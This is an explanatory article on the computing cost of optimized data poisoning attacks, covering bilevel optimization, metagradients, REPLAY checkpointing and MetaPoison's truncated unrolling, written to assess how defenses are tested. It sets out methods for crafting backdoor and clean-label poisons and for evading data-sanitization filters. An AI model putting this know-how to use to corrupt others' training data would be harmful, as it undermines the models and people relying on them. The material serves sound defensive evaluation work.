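# The computing cost of adaptive data poisoning attacks and the shortcuts used to test defenses

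## Why does attacking a training pipeline mean solving one optimization inside another?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters or adds examples in a machine learning model's training data. The victim unknowingly trains on them, and the finished model misbehaves in a way the attacker planned. Developers are vulnerable to this because they gather data from sources they do not control. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes datasets that bots harvest from the web, where anyone can post corrupted files and wait for a bot to collect them.

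Attackers usually have one of three goals, which *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a model that reads street signs. In a targeted attack, the model mistakes one particular stop sign for a speed limit but still reads other signs correctly. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to react to a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, so that it reads any stop sign with the patch as a speed limit. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall accuracy.

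The poison budget is the share of the training data that the attacker may change. The perturbation bound is how far each changed example may move from its original, such as how much any pixel may brighten or darken. In a clean-label attack, the attacker stays within a tight bound and leaves the labels alone, so a person checking the images finds nothing wrong with them. The victim model is the model trained on the poisoned data. Attackers often lack access to it, so they prepare their poisons on a substitute, called a surrogate model. Evaluators who want to know the worst case usually assume the attacker has full knowledge of the victim.

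Some poisons take almost no computing. For example, an attacker can try to create a backdoor by pasting a patch onto some images and changing their labels. Cinà and colleagues note that such heuristic poisons may be less effective and easier to detect than optimized ones, which the attacker must compute from an explicit attack objective.

### The attacker's problem in symbols

Suppose the attacker changes a set of examples $D_p$ by amounts $\delta$, and the victim trains on them together with the clean data $D$. Slightly simplified from the notation of Cinà and colleagues, the attacker's problem is

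$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^*(\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{train}}\big(D \cup D_p^{\delta},\, \theta\big).$$

The expression after "subject to" is the inner problem. This is the victim's ordinary training, which finds the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest training loss on clean and poisoned data together. The solution $\theta^*(\delta)$ is the trained model. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses $\delta$ from the set $\Delta$, which contains every change that the budget and the perturbation bound permit.

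$L_{\text{adv}}$ measures how far the trained model is from doing what the attacker wants. For a targeted attack, it is the loss on the chosen input, computed with the attacker's preferred label. For a backdoor attack, it is the same kind of loss on inputs that carry the trigger. For an indiscriminate attack, it is minus the loss on clean held-out data. For targeted and backdoor attacks, Cinà and colleagues add a term for the loss on clean data, so that the model stays accurate and the victim doesn't become suspicious.

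Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem because the objective of one optimization depends on the result of another. The variable $\delta$ does not appear directly in $L_{\text{adv}}$. A poison affects the model only through training, so an attacker comparing two poisons has to determine or estimate which model each would produce.

### Adding the defense

The formula describes a victim who trains on whatever arrives. A more careful victim may filter the data first, add random noise during training, or use a robust training method that limits the influence of malicious examples. Let $T$ stand for the whole defended pipeline, from raw data to finished model, and let $s$ be the random seed that fixes the starting weights, the order of the data and any noise. The attacker now faces

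$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\, L_{\text{adv}}\big(T(D \cup D_p^{\delta};\, s)\big) \Big].$$

$T$ replaces the exact minimum because training in practice usually stops before reaching one. The attacker averages over $s$ because they cannot know which seed the victim will draw.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, wrote the attack in this averaged form. Their victim uses differentially private training, which adds calibrated noise so that no single example can change the outcome much, and their attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the values drawn from it. They also proved that if the attack cost is never negative, an attacker who changes $k$ examples cannot push the average cost below $e^{-k\epsilon}$ times its value on clean data, where a smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and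 ten changed examples, at least 37% of the original cost remains. The bound holds for every attack, including those nobody has computed, but the protection weakens as $k$ grows. The attacks they ran did less damage than the bound allows, which could be because the bound is loose or because the attacks were weak.

Filters have the same place in the formula. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied a defender who computes statistics $\beta$ from all the incoming data, such as the center of each class, discards the most unusual 5% of each class, and trains on the rest:

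$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{train}}\big((D \cup D_p) \cap F_\beta,\, \theta\big), \qquad \beta = B(D \cup D_p).$$

$F_\beta$ is the region of points that the filter keeps, and $B$ is the rule that computes the statistics. The poisons appear twice in the problem because they can shift both the model and the filter. An attack that accounts for both effects is adaptive, meaning that the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defense and optimizes it to succeed anyway.

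None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the five filters in their tests, but their own adaptive attacks did. With poisoned points amounting to 3% of the clean data, these attacks raised the error of a linear spam classifier on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. To evade a filter that removes isolated points, Koh and colleagues placed the poisoned points in tight clusters, so that each had close neighbors. For filters based on distance from a class center, they restricted the search to points the filter would keep.

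A poison optimized against an undefended model is not optimized to do either of these things. In a linear model, a poison gets much of its influence from its distance from the clean data, so an unconstrained search tends to move it where a filter will remove it. When such a poison fails, the evaluator learns that it did not suit the pipeline, but very little about what a better-informed attacker could do. Koh and colleagues warn that defenses tested only on basic attacks "might give a false sense of security".

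The measured damage also depends on how well the attacker optimizes. On images of handwritten 1s and 7s, with a much larger budget of 30%, an attack that treated the filter as fixed raised the error by only 1.1 percentage points. Re-fitting the filter during the search raised it by 7.5 points. Koh and colleagues report that an earlier attack, using a specialized optimization method, had raised it by 39 points at that budget. An evaluator who tried only the weakest attack would have thought the defense nearly sound. Some defenses do limit the damage, though. The same earlier work proved that at budgets of 3% or less, no attack can do much harm on these digits when two of the filters act together.

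### The price of one attempt

Evasion attacks, which target a model that has already been trained, take far less computation to optimize than poisoning attacks. The attacker alters an input while the model's parameters stay fixed, using one forward pass to measure how well the altered input works and one backward pass to calculate how to improve it.

Each change to the poison $\delta$ defines a new training problem. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard procedure as a loop that trains the model on the current poison, computes the gradient of the attack objective, moves the poison a little in that direction, and repeats until progress stops.

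Suppose that one training run makes 100 passes over 50,000 images, and so processes five million images. A search of 100 steps that trains the model again at each step processes 500 million. A 100-step attack on a finished model processes a single image 100 times. A convenient unit for the difference is the training-run equivalent, which is the computing that one ordinary training run of the victim model uses. This search uses at least 100 training-run equivalents, before counting the gradients or any repetition over random seeds.

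### Models that allow a shortcut

The early optimized attacks avoided much of this computation by choosing models whose training has a simple mathematical description. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) attacked a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Training it is a convex problem, so every local minimum of the loss is also a global one. The solution satisfies a known set of equations, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. If the attacker moves one training point slightly, the equations must still hold, and this determines how the solution changes.

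For a smooth loss without constraints, the argument takes two lines. Let $x$ be the poison, $w$ the model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ the training loss. At the solution $\hat w$ the gradient is zero, $\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x, \hat w) = 0$. Differentiating this equation with respect to $x$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \hat w}{\partial x} = -\big(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}\big)^{-1} \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x} \nabla_w \mathcal{L}.$$

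The matrix $\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}$, called the Hessian, describes the curvature of the loss. The chain rule turns this expression into the gradient of the attack objective without retracing the training run. Biggio and colleagues still had to re-solve the classifier after each step, but they used an incremental method to update the old solution with little computation. In their example runs on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

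Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, extended the approach to a broad class of convex learners by replacing the inner problem with its optimality conditions. Their method requires the attacker to change continuous quantities, so it does not cover label flipping. In one experiment, they wanted to make a spam filter ignore the word "credit". Erasing the word from every email would have worked, but it scored 390 on their measure of effort, compared with 232 for the optimized changes.

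For linear regression, the attacker needs no search. One example uses the number of frozen days per year on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin from 1900 to 2000, where an ordinary fit shows a decline of 0.1 days per year. The fitted slope is a fixed weighted sum of the recorded values, so a formula gives the smallest change to those values that hides the warming trend. If the attacker measures size by the sum of absolute changes, the best attack alters the value for a single year.

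Koh and colleagues used the optimality conditions in reverse, first picking a bad model and then solving for poisons that would make it the solution of the training problem. On the Enron data, this reached 17% error in 27 seconds on two processor cores. Repeated gradient steps on the poisons took 286 minutes to reach the same error, with a graphics card helping.

### What stays hard

These attacks solve only the inner problem exactly. The outer objective can still have many local maxima, and Biggio and colleagues claimed only to find good ones.

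A fast method for solving bilevel problems in general is unlikely to exist. Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, note that these problems are NP-hard even when the outer objective is linear and the inner one quadratic. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. According to *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025), bilevel problems are also NP-hard when both levels are linear, and even recognizing a local optimum is then NP-hard. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, showed that problems with polynomial objectives are a level higher in the standard hierarchy of difficulty. They note that the favorable case is a strongly convex inner problem, whose loss curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every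 direction, because its solution then varies smoothly with the outer choice.

Results of this kind concern the worst case, so they do not show that any particular pipeline is hard to attack. Biggio and colleagues did real damage with plain gradient ascent. But unless P = NP, no fast method can find the strongest poison for every pipeline, and an evaluator whose search has stalled cannot generally conclude that no stronger poison exists.

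The inner shortcut also fails for deep networks. Their loss is not convex, so the optimality equations hold at many settings of the parameters and do not single out the model that training will reach. Computing and inverting the Hessian also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters, and memory proportional to the square, as Muñoz-González and colleagues note. For a network of ten million parameters, the matrix has $10^{14}$ entries, or 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Iterative solvers avoid storing the matrix, but the formula still requires training to have reached its minimum to high precision. Network training rarely does, so the gradient may be too inaccurate to use. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore differentiated through the steps of training instead of using the optimality equations.

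## What would the exact attack cost?

To improve a poison by gradient steps, an attacker needs to know how a small change in each value they control would affect the finished model. One way to measure this is to change one value, train again, and compare the two models. With 1,000 poisoned color images of 32 by 32 pixels, the attacker controls 3,072,000 values, so a single gradient would take about three million training runs. Reverse-mode differentiation, the method that computes the gradients in ordinary neural network training, can produce the whole gradient with about as much computation as a few training runs. But it works backward through the training run and needs the details of every step.

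### The gradient of a training run

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, call this quantity a metagradient. It is the gradient of a trained model's behavior with respect to its training data or settings, taken through the training run. They write training as a sequence of updates,

$$s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z), \qquad t = 0, \dots, T-1.$$

Here $z$ holds the values the attacker controls, such as the pixels of the poisoned images. The state $s_t$ is everything the optimizer carries from one step to the next, including the model's weights and, for the widely used Adam optimizer, two running averages per weight. The update $h_t$ includes the batch of data for step $t$. The attack objective $\phi(s_T)$ depends only on the final state.

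A change in $z$ affects $s_{t+1}$ directly if the batch contains a poisoned image. It also affects it indirectly, because $s_t$ has already changed:

$$\frac{d s_{t+1}}{dz} = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}\,\frac{d s_t}{dz} + \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial z}.$$

Applying this equation again and again, from the last step to the first, gives the metagradient as a sum over steps:

$$\frac{d\phi(s_T)}{dz} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \frac{\partial h_{t-1}(s_{t-1}, z)}{\partial z}, \qquad A_t = \frac{\partial \phi(s_T)}{\partial s_t}.$$

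Each term multiplies the direct effect of the poison on one update by $A_t$, which measures how much the state at step $t$ matters for the final objective. $A_T$ is simply the gradient of the attack objective at the finished model. The others follow from a backward recursion:

$$A_t = A_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t(s_t, z)}{\partial s_t}.$$

For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the last factor is $I - \eta H_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch loss at $s_t$. Because $A_{t+1}$ is a vector, software can compute its product with $H_t$ without building the matrix, using about as much computation as a few gradients. This calculation still requires $s_t$. Training produces the states in the order $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, but the recursion uses them in reverse. By the time the recursion can begin, an ordinary training run has overwritten every state except the last.

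A model with one weight $s$ shows what the sum measures. Suppose the training loss is $\tfrac12(s - z)^2$, the learning rate is 0.1, and the attacker's objective is the final weight. Each update is $s_{t+1} = 0.9\,s_t + 0.1\,z$, so $A_t = 0.9^{T-t}$ and the metagradient is $1 - 0.9^T$, which is 0.65 after 10 steps and 0.995 after 50. The optimality equations used against convex models would give 1 in both cases, which is correct only if training has reached the minimum.

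### Storing, avoiding or reversing the history

Standard software for automatic differentiation records every intermediate result of a computation, which takes far too much memory for a whole training run. Even a toy classifier of handwritten digits would need terabytes, according to Engstrom and colleagues. A method that uses less memory saves one optimizer state per step and recomputes the intermediate results within each step when the recursion reaches it. For a model with a billion parameters trained with Adam, one state takes 12 bytes per parameter (four for the weight and four for each running average), or 12 GB. A run of 10,000 steps would need 120 TB.

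Forward-mode differentiation doesn't need to store earlier training states, because it updates $ds_t/dz$ alongside training. This matrix has one column for every value in $z$, and Mehra and Hamm say the computing time is proportional to the number of values times the number of steps. That tradeoff is worthwhile for two settings, such as a learning rate and a regularization strength. For 3,072,000 pixel values, it takes about as much computing time as changing them one at a time.

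Another idea is to run training in reverse, starting from the finished weights and undoing one update at a time while computing the recursion, so that only one state is kept in memory. In 2017 Muñoz-González and colleagues used this technique, called back-gradient optimization, for the first poisoning attack that differentiated through all the layers of a deep network. They took it from earlier work on tuning training settings.

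Gradient descent is hard to reverse because each step, $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla \ell(w_t)$, uses the gradient at $w_t$, the state the method is meant to recover. Their algorithm substitutes the gradient at $w_{t+1}$, so the recovered path only approximates the real one. They count gradient descent among the procedures that can be traced backward, while Engstrom and colleagues list it as irreversible.

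Gradient descent with momentum is reversible in theory, because the state includes the last change to the weights, which one can subtract. But recovering the change before that requires dividing by the momentum coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.9, the division alone multiplies a rounding error by about 38,000 over 100 steps. Exact reversal requires a fixed-precision number format that large-scale training does not support.

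Muñoz-González and colleagues ran small experiments, cutting off training after 60 to 200 steps for the simpler models. On handwritten digits, poisons making up less than 6% of the data almost doubled the error of a linear classifier. They then attacked a convolutional network of more than 450,000 parameters, using ten poisons and 1,000 training images. The network's error rose slightly, but not significantly, while a linear classifier's error rose from 2% to 4.3% in the same setting. They suggested that deep networks might be more resilient, at least in this simple case. The very small number of poisons or the approximate gradient could also explain the result, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

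Implicit differentiation, the shortcut for convex models, uses the inverse Hessian instead of the training history. Its accuracy isn't guaranteed on deep networks. Mehra and Hamm tried it on synthetic problems whose Hessian has no inverse, and it failed to reach the solution even after they added a term to make the matrix invertible. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses a factored approximation of the curvature, which is much easier to invert than the full Hessian. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of editing a training example, also need the inverse Hessian.

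Mehra and Hamm proposed a penalty method that avoids the inverse. It optimizes the poison and the model's weights together, with a growing penalty on the size of the training gradient, so that the weights end up near a point where training would stop. *BROS* (2026) also avoids repeating the full inner optimization, by advancing the inner and outer problems in a single loop. It saves memory by working in random subspaces, though the memory needed for activations, the intermediate outputs of the network's layers, remains a limitation.

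Methods like these can be good at finding poisons, but they leave out the path training took. For example, the implicit formula cannot capture the effect of changing the learning rate, because the learning rate does not appear in the loss.

### Replaying the run

Engstrom and colleagues compute the exact metagradient with an algorithm called REPLAY, which stores a few states and recomputes the rest. REPLAY requires deterministic training, so they fix the order of the data, the random image augmentations and every other random choice. Restarting from a saved state then reproduces the original run exactly. The simplest scheme of this kind saves every other state and recomputes the missing ones, which halves the storage but adds $T/2$ steps.

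REPLAY applies the idea recursively, using a tree in which every node has $k$ children. For 10,000 steps and $k = 10$, it proceeds as follows:

1. Run the whole training and save ten evenly spaced states, at steps 0, 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 9,000.
2. Restart from step 9,000 and save every hundredth state up to 9,900.
3. Restart from step 9,900 and save every tenth state up to 9,990.
4. Restart from step 9,990 and save every state.
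5. Carry the backward recursion through these last ten steps, delete their states, and restart from step 9,980 to get the ten before them.

When the recursion has passed step 9,900, the algorithm deletes that group and fills in the hundred steps before it. It repeats this until it reaches the start of training.

The tree has $\log_k T = 4$ levels and holds at most ten states on each, so storage never exceeds $k \log_k T = 40$ states. Over the whole traversal, each level recomputes every training step once. Together with the original run, this makes $1 + \log_k T = 5$ training runs. For the billion-parameter model, the choice of $k$ trades storage against computing:

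| States kept at once | Storage | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 120 TB | 1 |
| 200 ($k = 100$) | 2.4 TB | 3 |
| 40 ($k = 10$) | 480 GB | 5 |
| About 27 ($k = 2$) | About 320 GB | About 14 |

The 480 GB would not fit on one graphics card, but it would fit on an ordinary disk.

### From one gradient to an attack

These runs only supply the states. The recursion requires further computation because every training step includes a backward pass, which computes the gradient for the update. Differentiating the step means going backward through that backward pass. According to Engstrom and colleagues, this takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass.

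By the usual rule of thumb, a backward pass takes twice as much computing as a forward pass. The recursion then adds the equivalent of 1.3 to 2 training runs, and the total for $k = 10$ is six or seven. The actual time would be longer, because the implementation needs 32-bit arithmetic and the specialized software that speeds up normal training has no counterpart for this operation. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes the computing REPLAY needs as comparable to that of training, which is most accurate when there is enough storage to make $k$ large.

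An attack of 100 gradient steps would therefore take as much computing as 600 to 700 training runs. More machines cannot shorten it much, because each step starts from the poison the previous step produced. If one training run takes a day, the attack takes almost two years. Engstrom and colleagues note the same drawback in an experiment on learning rates, where 50 metagradient steps matched a search over more than 1,000 schedules, but the search could have run on many machines at once.

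A metagradient is computed for one deterministic training run, with a fixed random seed, but the attacker wants a poison that works on average over the seeds the victim might draw. The attacker can compute several metagradients at each step, one per seed, and these can run in parallel. Or they can draw a new seed at every step, as Engstrom and colleagues did when they poisoned an image classifier. This adds no computation, but each gradient then reflects the peculiarities of a single run.

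Having many target inputs is less of a problem. Differentiation is linear, so one pass gives the gradient of any weighted sum of objectives, such as the total loss on a thousand images. Separate gradients for separate targets normally take one pass each, but Chen and colleagues found a way to estimate many of them from fewer passes. They tested it on an image classifier with ten million parameters, computing the influence of the training examples on 500 test images. The relative error was 16% with 100 passes instead of 500, and 49% with 50 passes. Each pass also needed a forward-mode pass. An evaluator could use this method to choose starting points for many targeted attacks. After the first step, though, each attack has its own poisoned dataset and training run, so the attacks can share little computation.

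Each step can now be computed with much less memory. Standard software runs reverse mode on top of reverse mode and stores the activations from both. In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) replaced one of the two reverse passes with a forward pass that stores no activations. This works because a Hessian is symmetric, so multiplying it by a vector gives the same result from either side. In tests on language models, the change reduced activation memory by about three quarters in 80% of configurations, and by more than 90% at best. The median time saving was 12%.

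Their gradients are exact, but they looked back over only two to eight training steps in their main comparison. The saving also does not apply to stored optimizer states, so the 480 GB in the example would not change.

Engstrom and colleagues have computed metagradients for models of up to two billion parameters, but their largest calculations covered far fewer training steps than the billion-parameter example. These calculations were for data selection, and $z$ was a set of weights on training examples that entered at a single step near the end of the run, so the recursion could stop at that step. For CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, it was step 2,800 of 3,125. For the language model Gemma-2B, it was 150 steps before the end of a fine-tuning run that trained only a small set of added weights. Poisoned examples usually appear throughout training, so an exact attack has to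 follow the recursion back to the first of them.

### When the exact gradient is no use

Even after all this computation, the gradient may not improve the poison. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, many of the values were plus or minus infinity, and the gradients were generally unhelpful.

One reason is that the recursion multiplies thousands of factors together. In plain gradient descent, a direction with curvature $\lambda$ contributes a factor of $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step. The factor is larger than 1 where the curvature is negative, and below $-1$ where the learning rate is too large for the curvature. Multiplying 10,000 factors of 1.01 gives about $10^{43}$, more than 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

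*Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)* (2026) measures this growth directly on a problem whose true gradient is known from a formula. It compares the estimated gradients with the true gradient at 225 settings of the outer variables, with 100 random starting points for each. The estimates agreed well with the true gradient over a small number of steps, but became several orders of magnitude too large as the number of steps increased.

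Even a gradient computed without numerical error gives the slope only at the current poison. If the slope changes completely within a tiny distance, a step of useful size may go the wrong way. A function is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. A gradient descent step with step size $1/\beta$ then lowers the function by at least $\|\nabla f\|^2 / (2\beta)$. A rough function has a large $\beta$, so the guaranteed progress per step is small, and each step of a poisoning attack requires several training runs.

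Metasmoothness is the corresponding property of a training procedure. A metasmooth procedure responds steadily to gradual changes in its data. Engstrom and colleagues measure it without computing any metagradients, so that errors in the metagradient cannot affect the result. They choose a random direction $v$ in which to change the data and a small distance $h$, and train three models with the same seed. One uses the original data, one uses data moved by $hv$, and one uses data moved by $2hv$. If the resulting parameters are $\theta_0$, $\theta_h$ and $\theta_{2h}$, the score is

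$$\hat S = \sum_i w_i \,\operatorname{sign}(\theta_h - \theta_0)_i \,\operatorname{sign}(\theta_{2h} - \theta_h)_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{|\theta_{2h} - \theta_0|_i}{\sum_j |\theta_{2h} - \theta_0|_j}.$$

The score is 1 if every parameter that moves continues in the same direction during the second half of the change. It falls when parameters reverse, and parameters that moved further overall count for more. The test covers only one direction from one starting point, so it could miss roughness elsewhere. It still strongly predicted success in their experiments, which perturbed the pixels of 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The smoother the training procedure, the more gradient steps could raise the model's loss.

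Standard procedures scored poorly, but fairly small changes to the network improved their scores. The two crucial changes were placing batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, before each nonlinear function instead of after it, and scaling down the final layer's output. Network width and batch size also mattered, and the smooth version used average pooling instead of max pooling.

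For models trained with Adam, they added a small constant under a square root in the update rule. The slope of a square root is infinite at zero, so without the constant, a running average close to zero can make the metagradient become extremely large. The smoothest procedures lost little accuracy.

When a training run is smooth enough, the exact gradient can accurately predict how changing the data would change the model. Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) uses metagradients to predict the effect of removing some of the training data. Chen and colleagues tested these predictions by removing examples at random and retraining, with 300 retrained models for each amount removed. For a language model of 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 examples, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was above 0.99 whether they removed 1% or 5% of the examples. For an image classifier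 trained from scratch, it was 0.91 at 1% and 0.78 at 5%. Instead of removing examples at random, an attacker looks for changes with a large effect, where a linear prediction is more likely to fail, so the attacker has to recompute the gradient as the poison changes.

The attacker also can't make the victim train smoothly. Engstrom and colleagues optimized their poisons on a metasmooth version of the training procedure, then tested them on a standard version, where they did less damage, though still a considerable amount. So even an evaluator with exact gradients may have to optimize the attack on a stand-in for the pipeline under test. If a defense makes training less smooth, the search for poisons may stall even though strong ones exist. Three training runs are enough for a first check of how smooth the training is.

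## What is lost by looking only a few training steps ahead?

An attacker who cannot afford to differentiate through a whole training run can differentiate through part of it. The metagradient is a sum with one term per training step, so the attacker can keep the last $K$ terms and drop the rest:

$$\frac{d\phi(s_T)}{dz} \approx \sum_{t=T-K+1}^{T} A_t \, \frac{\partial h_{t-1}(s_{t-1}, z)}{\partial z}.$$

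This shortcut is called truncated unrolling, and $K$ is its horizon. The attacker stores $K$ states instead of $T$ and stops the backward recursion after $K$ steps. Starting from a partly trained network also avoids most of the forward training.

Unrolling even 60 to 200 training steps took so much memory that Muñoz-González and colleagues crafted one poison at a time, as Goldblum and colleagues note. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) unrolled only two steps in *MetaPoison*, the first attack to succeed with clean-label poisons against deep networks trained from scratch.

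### How the two-step attack works

Suppose a surrogate network has weights $\theta_0$ at some point in its training. The attacker trains it for two more steps on data that includes the poisons, measures the attack loss, and adjusts the poisons to lower it:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(D \cup D_p^\delta, \theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \eta \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(D \cup D_p^\delta, \theta_1),$$

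$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \rho \, \nabla_\delta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2).$$

Here $\eta$ is the network's learning rate and $\rho$ is the step size for the poisons. The attacker hopes that poisons which push the weights slightly in the right direction over two steps will keep doing so throughout the victim's training.

With a single surrogate, this failed. The poisons suited that network's weights at that moment and did not steer new networks toward the attacker's goal. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 surrogates at different stages of training:

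1. Train the surrogates for different lengths of time, from zero epochs to 23. An epoch is one pass over the training data.
2. Copy each surrogate and train the copy for two steps on data that includes the poisons.
3. Average the attack loss over the 24 copies, compute its gradient with respect to the poisons, and change the poisons within the perturbation bound.
4. Discard the copies and train each surrogate for one more epoch on ordinary data. When a surrogate reaches the end of its range, restart it from new random weights.
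5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the poisons have changed 60 times.

Staggering the surrogates favors poisons that work at any stage of training, and restarting them favors poisons that work from any initial weights. But the stages cover only about the first 24 epochs, and the victims trained for 200. The surrogates also go back to training on ordinary data after every look ahead, so the search never measures how the poisons affect a network that has trained on them for a long time.

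Huang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, mostly by altering images of dogs so that the victim would label a particular bird as a dog. They chose ten target images and trained six victims on each set of poisons. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images, a budget of 1%, the attack succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. An older method, which makes the poisons resemble the target in the network's internal features, never succeeded at any budget.

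### Two counts of the cost

Huang and colleagues calculated that each poison takes 5,760 forward and backward passes (2 unrolled steps × 2 for backpropagating through them × 60 changes to the poisons × 24 surrogates). Crafting 500 poisons took about 6 GPU-hours, or six hours on one graphics card.

Later that year, in *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) counted 8,893 epochs for the same attack. In practice, each unrolled step represents one epoch, a sweep through the whole dataset in small batches, and each poison goes through the network once per epoch. So 5,760 passes per poison correspond to about 5,760 epochs.

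The later count adds 2,880 epochs for the ordinary training between changes to the poisons, and 253 for training the surrogates beforehand. The 253 is an arithmetic error. The numbers from 0 to 23 add up to 276, which would make the total 8,916. The 2,880 looks too high because it includes the doubling for backpropagation through unrolled steps, which ordinary training doesn't need. Without that doubling, the ordinary training comes to 1,440 epochs and the total to 7,476.

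For a victim that trains for 200 epochs, these totals are equivalent to 37 to 45 training runs. Sixty steps with exact metagradients, at six or seven runs each, would take 360 to 420 runs. The reported times suggest that MetaPoison used even less compute. Loading pretrained surrogates saved about one of the six GPU-hours. If 276 epochs take an hour, the other five hours are enough for only about 1,400 epochs, so the program may have processed much less data than either total implies.

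The attack still takes a lot of computing time on large datasets. Geiping and colleagues estimated that using MetaPoison to poison ImageNet, which has over a million images, would take more than 500 GPU-days on their hardware for an 18-layer network.

### Why two steps might be enough

Huang and colleagues defended the short horizon partly by citing a theorem from Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*. The theorem assumes that training uses gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, and that the training loss is smooth and curves upward by at least $m$ in every direction. The error of the truncated gradient is then at most

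$$\frac{(1 - \eta m)^K}{\eta m} \; \|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}\| \; B,$$

where $B$ limits the direct effect of the outer variables on any one training step. The error bound therefore shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows. If the loss curves upward only near the end of training, a weaker bound applies, with a factor that doubles for every step the attacker leaves out.

Two steps can be too few even when the bound shrinks exponentially. With $\eta m = 0.1$, a horizon of two steps reduces the bound by only 19%, and reducing it by a factor of 100 takes 44 steps. Two steps would capture 95% of the effect only in directions where the learning rate times the curvature is at least 0.78. Deep networks also violate the assumption about curvature. In a test on a network that classifies handwritten characters, Shaban and colleagues found exponential shrinkage only when they added a penalty that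 held the weights near fixed values.

An inaccurate gradient can still be useful. One of their experiments resembles poisoning in form, because the outer variables belong to individual training examples. They took 5,000 images of handwritten digits, half with wrong labels, and learned how much weight to give each one. Training a linear classifier took 100 steps. Test accuracy was 87.5% with a horizon of one step, 88.1% with five and 88.3% with all 100, and the five-step version ran about twice as fast as the full one.

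However, those experiments ran the forward training to its end and shortened only the backward recursion, whereas MetaPoison shortens both. On the character task, shortening both, with one training step instead of 50, gave an accuracy of 96.6%, compared with 97.7% for the full forward run and a one-step recursion. The comparison isn't exact, because MetaPoison starts from partly trained surrogates, but it suggests that the point in training at which the attacker measures the loss matters as well as the length of the recursion.

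Huang and colleagues also argued that numerical error grows with every step of the recursion, so a long recursion may add more error than useful information. Standard training routines do have this problem, though Engstrom and colleagues later reduced it by making training smoother.

Their remaining argument is about overfitting. A poison optimized through one entire training run may exploit chance details of that run that the victim's run will not share. A short horizon gives it less opportunity to do this, so it would act as a form of regularization.

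The experiments show that overfitting is a danger. Poisons crafted on one surrogate were ineffective, and success rose with the number of surrogates until it leveled off at around 24. Restarting the surrogates from new weights raised the success rate from 51% to 60% over 100 victims. But these experiments varied the surrogates, not the horizon, and averaging exact gradients over several seeds would also reduce overfitting without shortening the horizon. The regularization argument is most convincing when the computing budget is fixed and the choice is between many short lookaheads and a few long ones.

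### Directions that move slowly

The earlier one-weight example, in which training pulls a weight $w$ toward a value $z$ that the poison sets, can be extended to show what truncation leaves out. If the loss has curvature $\lambda$, the sensitivity of the weight to the poison after $K$ steps is

$$\frac{d w_K}{d z} = 1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^K.$$

Now take two such weights, a fast one with $\eta\lambda = 0.1$ and a slow one with $\eta\lambda = 0.001$:

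| Steps $K$ | Sensitivity of the fast weight | Sensitivity of the slow weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.002 | 95 to 1 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 0.012 | 60 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.095 | 10.5 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | about 1 to 1 |

By the end of a 5,000-step run, the poison almost completely determines both weights. But an attacker who looks only two steps ahead would conclude that the slow weight hardly responds to the poison.

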